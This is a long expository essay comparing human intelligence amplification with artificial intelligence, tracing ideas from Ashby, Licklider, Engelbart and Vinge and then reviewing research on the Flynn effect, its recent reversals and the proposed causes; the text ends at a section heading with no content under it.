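# Intelligence amplification versus artificial intelligence: can human cognitive enhancement keep pace with machines?

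## Amplifying human minds and building artificial ones: history and basic terms

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing, by any method, what a person or group can understand and solve. The methods include schooling, nutrition, drugs, genetic selection, brain implants, writing, computers and better-run committees. Artificial intelligence (AI) means building machines that understand and solve problems themselves. The two projects have shared people and ideas since the 1950s, and the distinction between them was unclear from the start. For example, the paper that gave intelligence amplification its name describes a machine that would find answers with hardly any human help.

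### From the amplifier to the singularity

Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he wrote that very few people have an IQ over 150 and nobody has one over 200, so a civilisation with problems beyond its understanding gains little by searching for a cleverer leader. He compared this with heavy engineering, for which the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but Watt's steam engine eventually helped. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower and controls a thousand, a ratio of ten thousand to one. The same ratio applied to an ordinary IQ of 100 gives what Ashby called "an I.Q of a million".

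Ashby's design treats problem-solving as selection. Any random process will eventually produce the right answer, so the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. A small selection can trigger a much larger one. Someone who chooses between two plumbers, Green and Brown, makes a one-bit selection. If they choose Green, a secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). In the machine version, people state the conditions they want, such as unemployment below 100,000 and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and connect a device to the economy. The device makes random changes until the conditions hold, then stops. The resulting arrangement is the answer, and nobody had to foresee it. Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat, which searched about 300,000 random settings for one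 that held four needles steady at the centre.

Blind search of this kind could take far too long. A problem with 1,000 components and 100 options for each has 100^1000 combinations, too many to test at any conceivable speed. But if the solver can settle each component separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. The method's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether real problems can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often could be, but admitted that nobody had properly studied the question.

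People do little in this scheme beyond building the device and naming the goal. A present-day reader would probably call it AI. It appeared in a volume co-edited by John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" the year before.

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. In one case, he spent several hours on calculations and then a few seconds looking at the results. One person observing himself is weak evidence, as he knew, but the record suggested the division of labour that Licklider (1960) proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle the rare cases that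 nobody had planned for. Computers would do the clerical work between decisions, fast enough to keep up with a person's thinking.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where people stayed on to do whatever could not be mechanised. As machines improve, a worker can go from being a partner to filling those gaps without losing any ability, and Licklider more or less expected that to happen. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He thought this interim period should be the most creative in human history.

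Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set no end date for human augmentation. He was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, where his group later invented the computer mouse. He considered every educated adult already augmented, as a human being using language, artifacts and methodology in which he or she is trained (an "H-LAM/T system"). A change in any part of this system affects the others. A writer with a machine that copies old passages instantly, for example, can draft in any order, keep track of more strands of an argument, and take on work that was too complicated before. Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", then accepted it with the proviso that native intelligence is unchanged and the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tools.

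Engelbart hoped for gains as large as those in personal travel since the days of the horse and the sailboat. To get them quickly, he proposed to augment computer programmers first, because they build the tools and better tools would help them build the next ones faster. People now discuss the same feedback loop in AI systems that help to develop their successors. Engelbart's version depends on trained people, though, so it can presumably go no faster than they learn. He did not see AI as a rival, and he named AI research as perhaps the most useful guide for the early work in the programme printed with his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*.

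By 1993, when Vernor Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the question had become who would surpass human intelligence first. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers alone, networks together with their users, people very closely linked to computers, or people improved by biologists. Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was probably a much easier road than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. Among other projects, he suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, in the hope that they would play better than either the human or the program alone.

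The argument that IA is easier because it starts from a finished design holds only if improvements can be attached to that design. Vinge said it would be vastly harder to add a fast connection to the brain on top of its existing paths. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. The best outcome he could picture was that humans would become their own successors. He had hoped to show that IA was also safer, but could not. One reviewer told him that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge granted that a machine built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human, whose ancestors evolved through millions of years of deadly competition.

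### What an IQ score measures

Ashby's IQ of a million cannot exist, and the reason matters for every comparison between people and machines.

The first IQ tests for children divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied the result by 100, hence "quotient". The publisher of a modern test instead gives it to a large sample of people of the same age, ranks their raw scores, and maps the ranks onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 per cent of the sample's scores, a score of 130 is higher than about 98 per cent, and a score of 145 is higher than about 99.9 per cent.

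An IQ score therefore gives a person's rank, not an amount of intelligence. A person who scores 130 is not 30 per cent more intelligent than a person who scores 100, because the scale has no true zero and its numbers are a convention. If publishers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 700 and 500, an apparent difference of 40 per cent. The step from 100 to 115 also may not cover as much ability as the step from 115 to 130. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test, which hides the Flynn effect, the rise in average test performance from one generation to the next during the twentieth century.

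This undercuts Ashby's opening evidence. He took the absence of scores above 200 as a sign that human intellect has bounds, as muscles do. It may well have bounds, but on a bell curve with the modern settings, only about one person in 76 billion would score above 200, so that range would be empty whatever the brain's limits.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well on one kind of mental task tended to do well on others. The general intelligence factor, or g, is the statistical factor that accounts for these positive correlations. In the simplest model, each test reflects g to some degree (its "loading") plus something specific to that test, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a digit-memory test 0.5, their correlation should be 0.4. A score on one test therefore helps predict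 a person's performance on quite different ones. But g, like IQ, describes differences between people, so the correlations would not change if everyone improved by the same amount.

Intelligence test scores do not mean the same thing for machines as they do for people. An examiner can work out where a program's raw score would fall among human scores, but cannot assume that the score predicts how the program would do on other tests, because the correlations between tests come from human populations. A pocket calculator would beat everyone at mental arithmetic and fail the vocabulary section entirely. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. If so, the score would not show how far the pair's ability exceeded what the test could measure. Comparing people with machines requires other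 measures: which tasks each can finish, how long they take, how often they make mistakes and how much they cost.

### Gains that stay and gains that go with the tool

Some kinds of amplification change the person. A child who learns to read better, for example, keeps the gain without further help. Other kinds last only as long as the tool is in use, and taking the tool away shows the difference. Engelbart did roughly this by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and hurried writing had to be bigger. He then asked how science or commerce would have developed if nobody had ever had a handier pencil. This was more a demonstration than an experiment, but it shows how much apparently native ability depends on simple tools. Many gains are mixed, because someone who has learned to work with a tool keeps the training when the tool is gone, though it may be less useful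 then.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of a person's thinking, which means that a gain can be the person's own even if it doesn't last. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, everyone would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat turning on a screen differently.

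Their better-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, recalls that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes to 53rd Street too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so on this view Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Clark and Chalmers pointed to four features that make the case convincing: Otto consults the notebook constantly, can easily get the information, accepts it automatically, and consciously endorsed it at some earlier time. They were unsure whether the last is necessary.

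Clark and Chalmers also anticipated the take-it-away test. A critic might hold that the real mind is the "Naked Mind", the abilities a person can bring to any situation without equipment. They agreed that these abilities are interesting in their own right, but denied that they mark the edge of the mind. They judged a resource by whether it is reliably available when its owner needs it, and pointed out that brains are also unavailable at times, as in sleep or drunkenness.

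In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make their objection with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that connecting an object to a thinker, however closely, does not make the object part of the thinking, because what goes on inside the object also matters.

An AI system fits the notebook example poorly for the opposite reason, because it does a great deal of processing itself. Otto's notebook holds only what he put there, whereas a chatbot can give an answer that its user has never seen, let alone endorsed. A careful user will check that answer rather than accept it automatically, which makes it a worse candidate for one of the user's own beliefs. The notebook also can't find a museum without Otto. If an AI system could have solved a problem on its own, it seems generous to call the solution an extension of the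 user's mind, even if the user relies on the system as constantly as Otto relies on his notes.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

The question whether people can keep pace with machines has at least three readings, and the answers can differ.

"Keeping pace" can mean three things. The first is equal ability, meaning that people, with or without tools, can solve what the machines can solve. Vinge's hope that humans might become their own successors is a hope for this kind of equality. The second is equal speed of improvement, which was the concern of Engelbart's plan to improve the improvers. Equal speed doesn't guarantee equal ability, because someone who starts behind and improves at the same rate stays behind. The third is remaining useful beside the machine, so that a person and a machine together deliver something the machine alone would not, or would deliver only at a higher cost.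 People can be useful in this way without being the machine's equal. In Licklider's partnership, they were much worse than the computer at most of what it did, but they were useful because they chose the goals. He wrote that they would do so "at least in the early years".

Matching machines in ability does not guarantee that people stay useful either. An accountant who is exactly as good as a program that costs a few pence an hour has kept pace, but clients have little reason to pay the accountant more than that. The commoditisation argument is that machine intelligence will turn problem-solving into a commodity that buyers can get from any supplier, without caring whether it is human or machine. The price of a person's thinking would then fall towards the cost of the cheapest machine that can do the same work, however clever the person is.

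## How much measured intelligence rose, and where it has stopped rising

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century. This rise, called the Flynn effect, is the longest record of how fast the measured abilities of whole populations have changed, which makes it a sensible baseline for judging whether people can keep pace with machines. The rise has slowed since the 1970s, and some scores are now falling. Psychologists disagree about whether people became more intelligent or only got better at particular kinds of test question.

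### Two ways to detect a rise

Publishers reset the average score with each new edition of a test, so one way to measure the rise is to give the same people an old edition and a new one. Each edition's scale is based on the scores of a sample the publisher tested (the test's "norms"). If the population has improved since the old sample was tested, people score lower on the new edition because they are compared with a sample that performed better.

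Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, compared scores on the 2008 and 2024 editions of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, using its publisher's data. A group of 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both editions about four weeks apart. Because people tend to do better at a second sitting, by 3.7 points for most adults on the newest edition, some took the old edition first and others the new one. They averaged 101.6 on the old edition and 99.7 on the new, a difference of 1.9 points, or 1.2 per decade. The same comparison between the 2008 edition and its predecessor had given 2.6 points per decade. Some of this slowdown may come from changes to the test, because scores on different subtests have risen at different rates. The publisher cut the number of subtests behind the overall score from ten to seven and altered others.

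Outdated norms inflate IQ scores, which can affect whether a defendant may be executed. American courts may not sentence people with an intellectual disability to death, and under professional guidelines examiners should subtract 0.3 points for every year since the test's norms were collected. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row, "Jerome D.", who scored 80 in 2024 on norms that were 16.5 years old. The correction is 16.5 × 0.3, or about 5 points, which lowers his score to 75, the highest that counted as a disability in that state. He also met the other criteria. If scores now inflate by only 1.2 points a decade, the correction is 16.5 × 0.12, or about 2 points, and his adjusted score of 78 would have been too high to qualify.

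The other way to detect a rise is to give the same test to people born in different years, as some armies have done with conscripts for decades. This avoids the problem of changing tests, but the results can mislead if the mix of people taking the test changes.

James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, used both methods. In 1984 he compared successive American tests and found gains of about three points a decade between 1932 and 1978, roughly 14 points in all. In 1987 he reported gains in 14 countries. Other researchers had noticed rising scores since the 1930s, but mostly attributed them to statistical artefacts or poor sampling.

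### About thirty points in a century

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples, covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on fluid tests, such as finding the next number in a series, which require reasoning but hardly any prior knowledge. They rose by 0.30 points a year on tests of spatial ability, such as recognising a rotated cube, and by 0.28 on full-scale IQ, which averages several kinds of subtest. Scores on crystallised tests, which require knowledge such as the meaning of a word or the capital of a country, rose by 0.21 points a year.

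At 0.28 points a year, the full-scale gain totals about 29 points over the whole period, or nearly two standard deviations. Full-scale scores rose by less than a point per decade in the earliest years, then by 7.2 points per decade from the 1920s to 1935. The rate was 2.1 from 1935 to 1947 and 3.0 from 1947 to 1976, and has since been about 2.3. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987, gaining only 0.04 points a year, and the yearly gain on fluid tests roughly halved after 1985.

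*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer synthesis from the University of Vienna that runs to 2025, gives a more mixed picture. It covers more than 3,000 score changes from over 2 million people and sorts them into more than 30 abilities, following the model of intelligence that most researchers now use. Depending on the ability, the change ranged from −0.11 to +0.30 points a year, or from a loss of about one point to a gain of three over a decade. The fastest gain is below the 0.41 points a year that Pietschnig and Voracek found for fluid tests. The two figures are not directly comparable because the categories differ, but the later data probably also reflect the slowdown. There is good reason to distrust any single figure for how much intelligence is rising now, because an overall average can hide gains in some abilities and losses in others.

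### Scores that have stalled or fallen

Since about 2000, researchers have reported falling scores in Denmark, Finland, Norway and several other countries. In the largest American study, *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023), Dworak, Revelle and Condon used answers from 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey, which included reasoning questions, between 2006 and 2018. For each age from 18 to 60, they compared people who took the survey in different years. The table converts their average results into IQ points per decade.

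| Type of question | Change per decade | Change after adjusting for education and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (35 questions) | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Matrix reasoning (finding the missing shape in a pattern) | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Letter and number series | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Verbal reasoning | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Three-dimensional rotation (2011 to 2018 only) | +4.5 | +2.0 |

*Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), Northwestern University's news release about the study, lists verbal reasoning among the abilities that fell. In the paper, however, Dworak and colleagues counted a change as a Flynn effect or its reversal only if it reached about three points a decade, and verbal reasoning did not change that much at any age. Before adjustment, the average falls in the other scores were also below this threshold. Scores fell most steeply among people in their late teens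 and early twenties.

The sample is huge but self-selected. Participants found the survey through search engines, social media and psychology websites, and nearly two-thirds were women. If the survey reached a different sort of person in 2018 than in 2006, the averages would change even if the population had not. Adjusting for education can also mislead, because students become a less select group as more people go to university. Comparing students in 2018 with students in 2006 could therefore show a decline even if no one's ability had changed. The rise in rotation scores is harder to explain this way, since a general drop in the volunteers' ability should have lowered those scores too.

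Results from German-speaking countries conflict more directly. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) studied representative samples of German secondary-school students from 2012, 2018 and 2022, 19,474 in all and mostly aged 15. Scores on a test of completing sequences of geometric figures fell by 4.7 to 5.2 points per decade. But in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Fuchs (2025) found that scores on a matrix test rose by about 4 points per decade between 2001 and 2024, in four samples totalling 1,223 people. Both tests involve reasoning about shapes. The samples differ in age and size, and Fuchs found no gain before 2011, but none of this obviously explains a gap of about nine points per decade. Fuchs thinks most declines reported in the wider literature reflect flawed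 methods or are limited to single abilities or single countries, though a global reversal remains possible.

### Whether the tests still measure the same thing

IQ scores must have risen partly for reasons other than a general increase in ability, unless the population of 1909 was far less capable than its history suggests. If the average person of 1909 would score about 70 on modern norms, then half the population would have met the usual IQ criterion for an intellectual disability, which few people believe.

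One possibility is that the same question measures different things in different generations. Suppose an army has used the same vocabulary test since the 1950s, and one of its words has since dropped out of use. A recruit today may get that question wrong while being just as good with words as a recruit in 1955 who got it right. Researchers call the absence of such shifts measurement invariance: people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score on a question, whichever generation they belong to. In a simple model, the score on a question or subtest is

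score = a + b × ability + chance,

where a reflects how easy the question is and b how strongly it depends on the ability. Invariance requires a and b to stay the same from one generation to the next. If a has changed, the average score can rise or fall while ability stays put.

French adults appeared to lose 3.8 IQ points between 1999 and 2009, a reversal of the earlier rise. Other researchers re-examined the individual questions and traced the fall to changes in how those questions worked, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024). They found no evidence that ability had declined.

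Researchers check for invariance by comparing the questions with one another. If some have become much harder relative to the rest, the test no longer measures ability in the same way. The German student test passed this check, and Oberleiter and colleagues concluded that ability itself had fallen. They may be right, but the check cannot detect a change that makes every question harder by the same amount. Switching from paper in 2012 to computers in later years could have had that effect, and most of the decline came between 2012 and 2018, when the format changed.

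Some of the best data come from Norway, where the armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954, with sections on matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. These scores underlie much of the case for a reversal, including *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) separated the sections and tested whether a change in general ability could account for the trends. Scores rose until 1993 mainly because men got better at matrices, and later fell mainly because they got worse at the word and number sections. Nordmo and colleagues concluded that general ability explained neither trend. The rise and fall in total scores therefore probably don't mean that the population became more intelligent and then less so.

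### Hollow gains or specialisation

If the average level of the general factor, g, rose and nothing else changed, scores should rise most on the tests that reflect g most strongly. For example, a 15-point rise in g would raise scores by 12 points on a vocabulary test with a g loading of 0.8, and by 7.5 points on a digit-memory test with a loading of 0.5. Pietschnig and Voracek found the opposite tendency, with smaller gains on the tests they classed as most closely related to g.

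Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, tested this pattern on 1,187 children from the Louisville Twin Study in Kentucky. Psychologists tested the children between 1957 and 1999, at ages 7 to 15, and most of them more than once. The study used three successive editions of the Wechsler test for children, so Giangrande and colleagues could use both ways of detecting a Flynn effect in the same sample. Both showed the effect. Full-scale scores rose by 3.05 points per decade of birth, and general ability scores dropped by about 11 points in total as the two newer editions came in.

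They then built a model in which all the gains ran through g, and tested whether each subtest, one at a time, departed from it. Eight of the eleven did. Scores on picture puzzles and a timed symbol-copying task rose more than their g loadings predicted, and scores on several verbal subtests rose less. Vocabulary gained 3.25 points per decade less than the model implied, and was one of three subtests with no significant rise by either method. But most departures were small or moderate, and in the model without them, general ability still rose by about 3.1 points per decade. The Louisville result therefore suggests a broad rise with further changes that varied by subtest, whereas the Norwegian result suggests hardly any general rise.

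The Louisville figures warrant some caution. A single general factor fit the data rather poorly, and Giangrande and colleagues assumed measurement invariance without testing it. Nearly 90 per cent of the children were white, all came from one area, and the data end before most of the reported reversals began.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued in 1998 that gains which do not follow g are "hollow", meaning that people have improved at certain subtests but have not become more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reject this for two reasons. The first is that g is a statistical summary and should not be confused with intelligence itself. The second, which is more persuasive, is that iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome and brain injury also lower test scores in ways that do not exactly track g, and nobody dismisses that damage as hollow. Gains that do not track g can therefore matter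 too.

Andrzejewski and colleagues favour specialisation as the explanation. Modern schooling and work reward people for developing particular abilities, so those abilities improve more than the rest. Their analogy is the decathlon. Good hurdlers tend to be good high jumpers as well, so one could calculate an "athletics g". An athlete who trains mainly for the high jump will at first gain more points there than they lose in other events, and their total will rise. Later the extra training yields less, the losses outweigh the gains, and the total falls, although the athlete has become more specialised rather than worse. The same process across generations would explain both the rise in IQ scores and the recent reversals.

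If it is true, correlations between tests should be getting weaker, because skill at one thing would be a poorer guide to skill at another. Andrzejewski and colleagues looked for this in 1,392 Austrians tested in three rounds centred on 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose on all six subtests between the first round and the last. A single general factor accounted for 90.8 per cent of the variation in 2005 and 89.2 per cent in 2018, a fall in the predicted direction but not a statistically significant one. The overall score also rose suspiciously fast after 2011, by over 14 points per decade, and Andrzejewski and colleagues warn against taking such figures literally. People in the last round were much better educated, with about 58 per cent having qualified for university or earned a degree, compared with 34 per cent in the first.

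Other Austrian evidence is mixed. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports that the correlations weakened significantly between 2005 and 2024. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* covers 204 air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016, whose scores rose on most subtests with no meaningful change in the correlations. This sample is small and highly selected, so it is weak evidence about the general population. Weaker correlations would not show how g itself had changed, because its average level could rise or fall while they weakened.

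There is little evidence of rising intelligence from outside the tests. Pietschnig and Voracek mention younger top-ranked chess players and growing numbers of patents and scientific papers, which some researchers have taken as signs of rising intelligence. Better training and more scientists could produce the same trends.

In 1987 Flynn thought the gains showed that IQ tests do not measure real intelligence. By 2012 he saw the gains as real advances in specific skills, especially the abstract classification and hypothetical reasoning that modern schools teach, but not as a uniform rise in general intelligence. His later view fits the uneven gains better than the view that they reflect no real improvement in ability, even though the evidence for weakening correlations is thin. On this view, the average person of 1909 would do badly on a modern test for much the same reason that a good all-round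 athlete loses to a specialist at the high jump, and a score of 70 would be a poor guide to their other abilities.

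## Why IQ scores rose and fell, and whether the rise could resume

In *It Runs in the Family*, Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues (2023) count more than a dozen plausible explanations for the Flynn effect, none of them generally accepted. The evidence is strongest for better living conditions and longer schooling. Both could still raise scores where people are poor or leave school early, but they have less room to do so in rich countries. The causes of the recent falls are less clear, though in Norway they were almost certainly environmental.

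### Comparing brothers

A population's average IQ score can change because children from the same kinds of family start to score differently, or because the mix of families changes. Some researchers have blamed the recent falls on the changing mix. They argue that more able parents have long had fewer children than less able ones, and that improvements in schools and health hid the effect on scores until those improvements stopped.

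Comparing brothers can test this. On average, a younger brother has neither better nor worse genes than an older one with the same parents. If scores fell only because less able couples had more children, the fall would appear between families but not between brothers, whereas a fall caused by changes in schools or habits would appear between brothers too.

Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg made this comparison using military test scores for most Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The average score of first-born sons rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. To estimate the trend among brothers, they adjusted for birth order, because later-born children tend to score a little lower (Bratsberg 2019, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*). Scores within families also rose until about 1975 and then fell, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families.

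They then looked only at families whose first two children were boys, and corrected for three things. The brother of a very high scorer usually scores closer to the average, whatever the trend. The gap between first and second sons can change over time. And towards the end of the period more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw data understated the fall. After these corrections, the trends within and between families matched completely. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found no sign that low-scoring men had more children, and if anything they had fewer.

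This is strong evidence against a genetic cause, and *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* also argues against any environmental influence that differs between families but not between brothers. Comparing brothers does not identify the cause, and it cannot distinguish a fall in ability from an outdated test, because outdated questions are also harder for the younger brother. The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Nordmo and colleagues that general ability explains neither the Norwegian rise nor the fall.

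American data seem to conflict with the Norwegian result. Wänström and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of mathematics scores in a national survey, which found most of the Flynn effect between families. They studied about 9,200 children from the same survey and found higher scores in families that had their first child later. But the mothers were all born between 1957 and 1964, so those who had their first child later were also older when they did, and older first-time mothers tend to be better educated. The Norwegian data do not have this problem and are probably the better evidence.

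### Food, schools, families and habits of thought

If better food and fewer childhood infections raised scores, the gains should be largest among the worst-off children and fade as deprivation disappears. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports that Danish conscripts' scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, particularly at the lower end, which fits the first prediction. However, Danish schools also concentrated on weaker pupils, which would produce the same pattern.

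Better-fed children should grow taller as well as score higher, so height is another check on the nutrition explanation. The economist William Dickens (2009), in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, pointed out that American height stopped rising in about 1952 while IQ scores kept going up. In Norway, height increased mostly among the tall and IQ mostly among low scorers. Dickens was arguing against a different theory, that marriage between more distant populations had produced healthier children, but the mismatch also counts against nutrition. It doesn't rule nutrition out, because a shortage of a nutrient such as iodine can harm the brain without a matching loss of height. James Flynn and Dickens thought that nutrition and disease control could have mattered a great deal until about 1950, and less afterwards.

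The evidence for schooling is much better. People with more education score higher on IQ tests, but abler children also stay in school longer, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that schooling raises scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people from studies that used three methods to address this problem.

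One method compares people who had the same test score in childhood but different amounts of schooling afterwards, and gives a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year. Another uses changes in the law that forced some pupils to stay in school longer, and gives 2.1 points. The last compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart, and gives 5.2 points.

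The 5.2-point estimate is the least useful for explaining adult scores. The children were about ten years old on average when tested, many of the tests covered material taught in school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood. By contrast, the gains from changes in schooling laws were as large at 71 as at 18. Between 1955 and 1972, for example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different areas at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers compared men from areas with and without the change, and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ at age 19 by 3.7 points. That estimate applies only to people who would otherwise have left school as early as the law allowed.

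The method that adjusts for childhood scores overstates the effect of education because it ignores measurement error in those scores. Suppose two children both score 110 at age ten, one on a good day and the other on a bad day. The child who had the bad day is abler, is more likely to go to university, and will probably score higher as an adult whatever the university teaches. The method treats the two children as equally able and attributes the difference in their adult scores to education. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on British people born in 1970, and also for a numeracy test at age 34 that was too easy to separate the best performers. The estimated gain from a year of higher education fell from about 1 point to 0.4, with somewhat more of it coming in the first two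 years.

Schooling can't account for the whole twentieth-century rise. At 2.1 points per year of school, a gain of 29 points would take about 14 extra years per person, more than most people have ever had in total. Better teaching could explain some of the rest, but Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, noted that after 1950 American and British gains were small or absent on the tests closest to school subjects, such as reading and arithmetic.

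Smaller families should raise scores if parents' time and money matter, because each child gets a larger share. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites research by Sundet, Borren and Tambs, who found that a decline in the number of large families explained part of the rise among Norwegian conscripts. But brothers grow up in a family of the same size, so family size can explain little of a trend that appears in full between brothers, at least for men born after 1962.

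Another proposal is that modern work and leisure made people better at the abstract thinking that many IQ questions require. This explanation predicts large gains on tests such as saying what two words have in common or completing a pattern, and small gains on vocabulary and arithmetic. Scores changed in roughly this way after 1950. But the explanation came after the pattern was known, and nobody has measured habits of thought separately from the tests whose gains they are supposed to explain.

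Familiarity with tests could also raise scores on unusual puzzles. It must explain some of the rise, since people tend to do better the second time they take a test. But the gains from practice presumably run out quickly, and scores rose for most of a century. Flynn and Dickens also cite indirect evidence that the gains began in Britain with people born as early as 1872, well before the first IQ test.

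### How a small cause could have a large effect

None of these causes looks big enough alone, and twin studies seem to make the rise harder to explain. Identical twins raised apart grow up with similar IQs. The psychologist Arthur Jensen used such evidence to estimate the heritability of IQ, the share of its variance within a population that is associated with genetic differences, at 75 per cent. The 25 per cent left for the environment corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.5 points (the square root of 0.25 × 15²). Flynn had found gains of up to 20 points in a single generation, or 2.7 of these standard deviations. If the environment alone caused this, the average person's environment would have to be better than that of 99.6 per cent of the previous generation. That is hard to believe, but genes change far too slowly to be the cause.

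Dickens and Flynn answered that ability and environment reinforce each other. A child who is slightly better at schoolwork enjoys it more, reads more and gets into a higher class, all of which improve the child's ability further. Suppose, using invented figures, that each point of advantage in one year leads to better surroundings that add 0.6 of a point in the next. A child with a genetic advantage of 4 points starts 4 points ahead. In the second year the child still has those 4 points, plus 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from better surroundings, for a lead of 6.4. The lead grows to 7.8 in the third year and eventually levels off at 4 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 10 points.

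An identical twin raised elsewhere would also end up 10 points ahead. A twin study would attribute all 10 points to genes, although 6 of those points came through the environment.

Now take a child with no genetic advantage who has an inspiring teacher for one year, which is also worth 4 points. When the teacher leaves, only the better surroundings remain, and the lead drops to 2.4 points, then 1.4, then 0.9. Dickens and Flynn argued that most environmental differences between people of the same generation come and go like this, so they look weak in twin studies. The same reasoning explains why heritability increases with age and why the benefits of children's enrichment programmes fade after the programmes end.

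A lasting change that reaches a whole generation, such as more demanding jobs, behaves like the genetic advantage. If it initially adds 3 points to everyone's IQ, the loop increases the gain to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 points. The change also makes everyone's friends, classmates and colleagues more able, and people rise to the expectations of those around them. Dickens and Flynn called this the social multiplier. If each one-point rise in the average adds another 0.2 points to everyone's IQ, the total gain is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 15 points. IQ can therefore be highly heritable within a generation and still rise substantially between generations because of the environment.

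The model also suggests why the gains need not follow the general factor, g. In *What is g?*, Dickens (2007) imagines that basketball games become twice as long and players cannot return after being substituted. Players would train mainly for endurance, which would make them better under the new rules. Their endurance would improve far more than their shooting, even if good players still tended to be good at everything.

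Critics have complained that the social multiplier is too vague to measure. Dickens replied that researchers already estimate such effects, in which a group's average performance influences each member. The individual loop has some independent support. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with schooling and with intelligence as natural experiments, and found that each raised the other. A year of education added about 2.4 IQ points. But many of the same variants affect both traits, so the method can't fully separate them.

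A bigger weakness is that the size of the multiplier depends heavily on the assumed strength of the social effect. In the example, changing the social effect from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the total gain from 15 points to 10, and changing it to 0.3 raises the gain to 30. Without good estimates of these numbers, the model shows that small causes could have produced the Flynn effect, but not that they did. A small lasting change for the worse could also grow into a large fall, and the model doesn't help identify that change.

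### Whether relying on devices caused the fall

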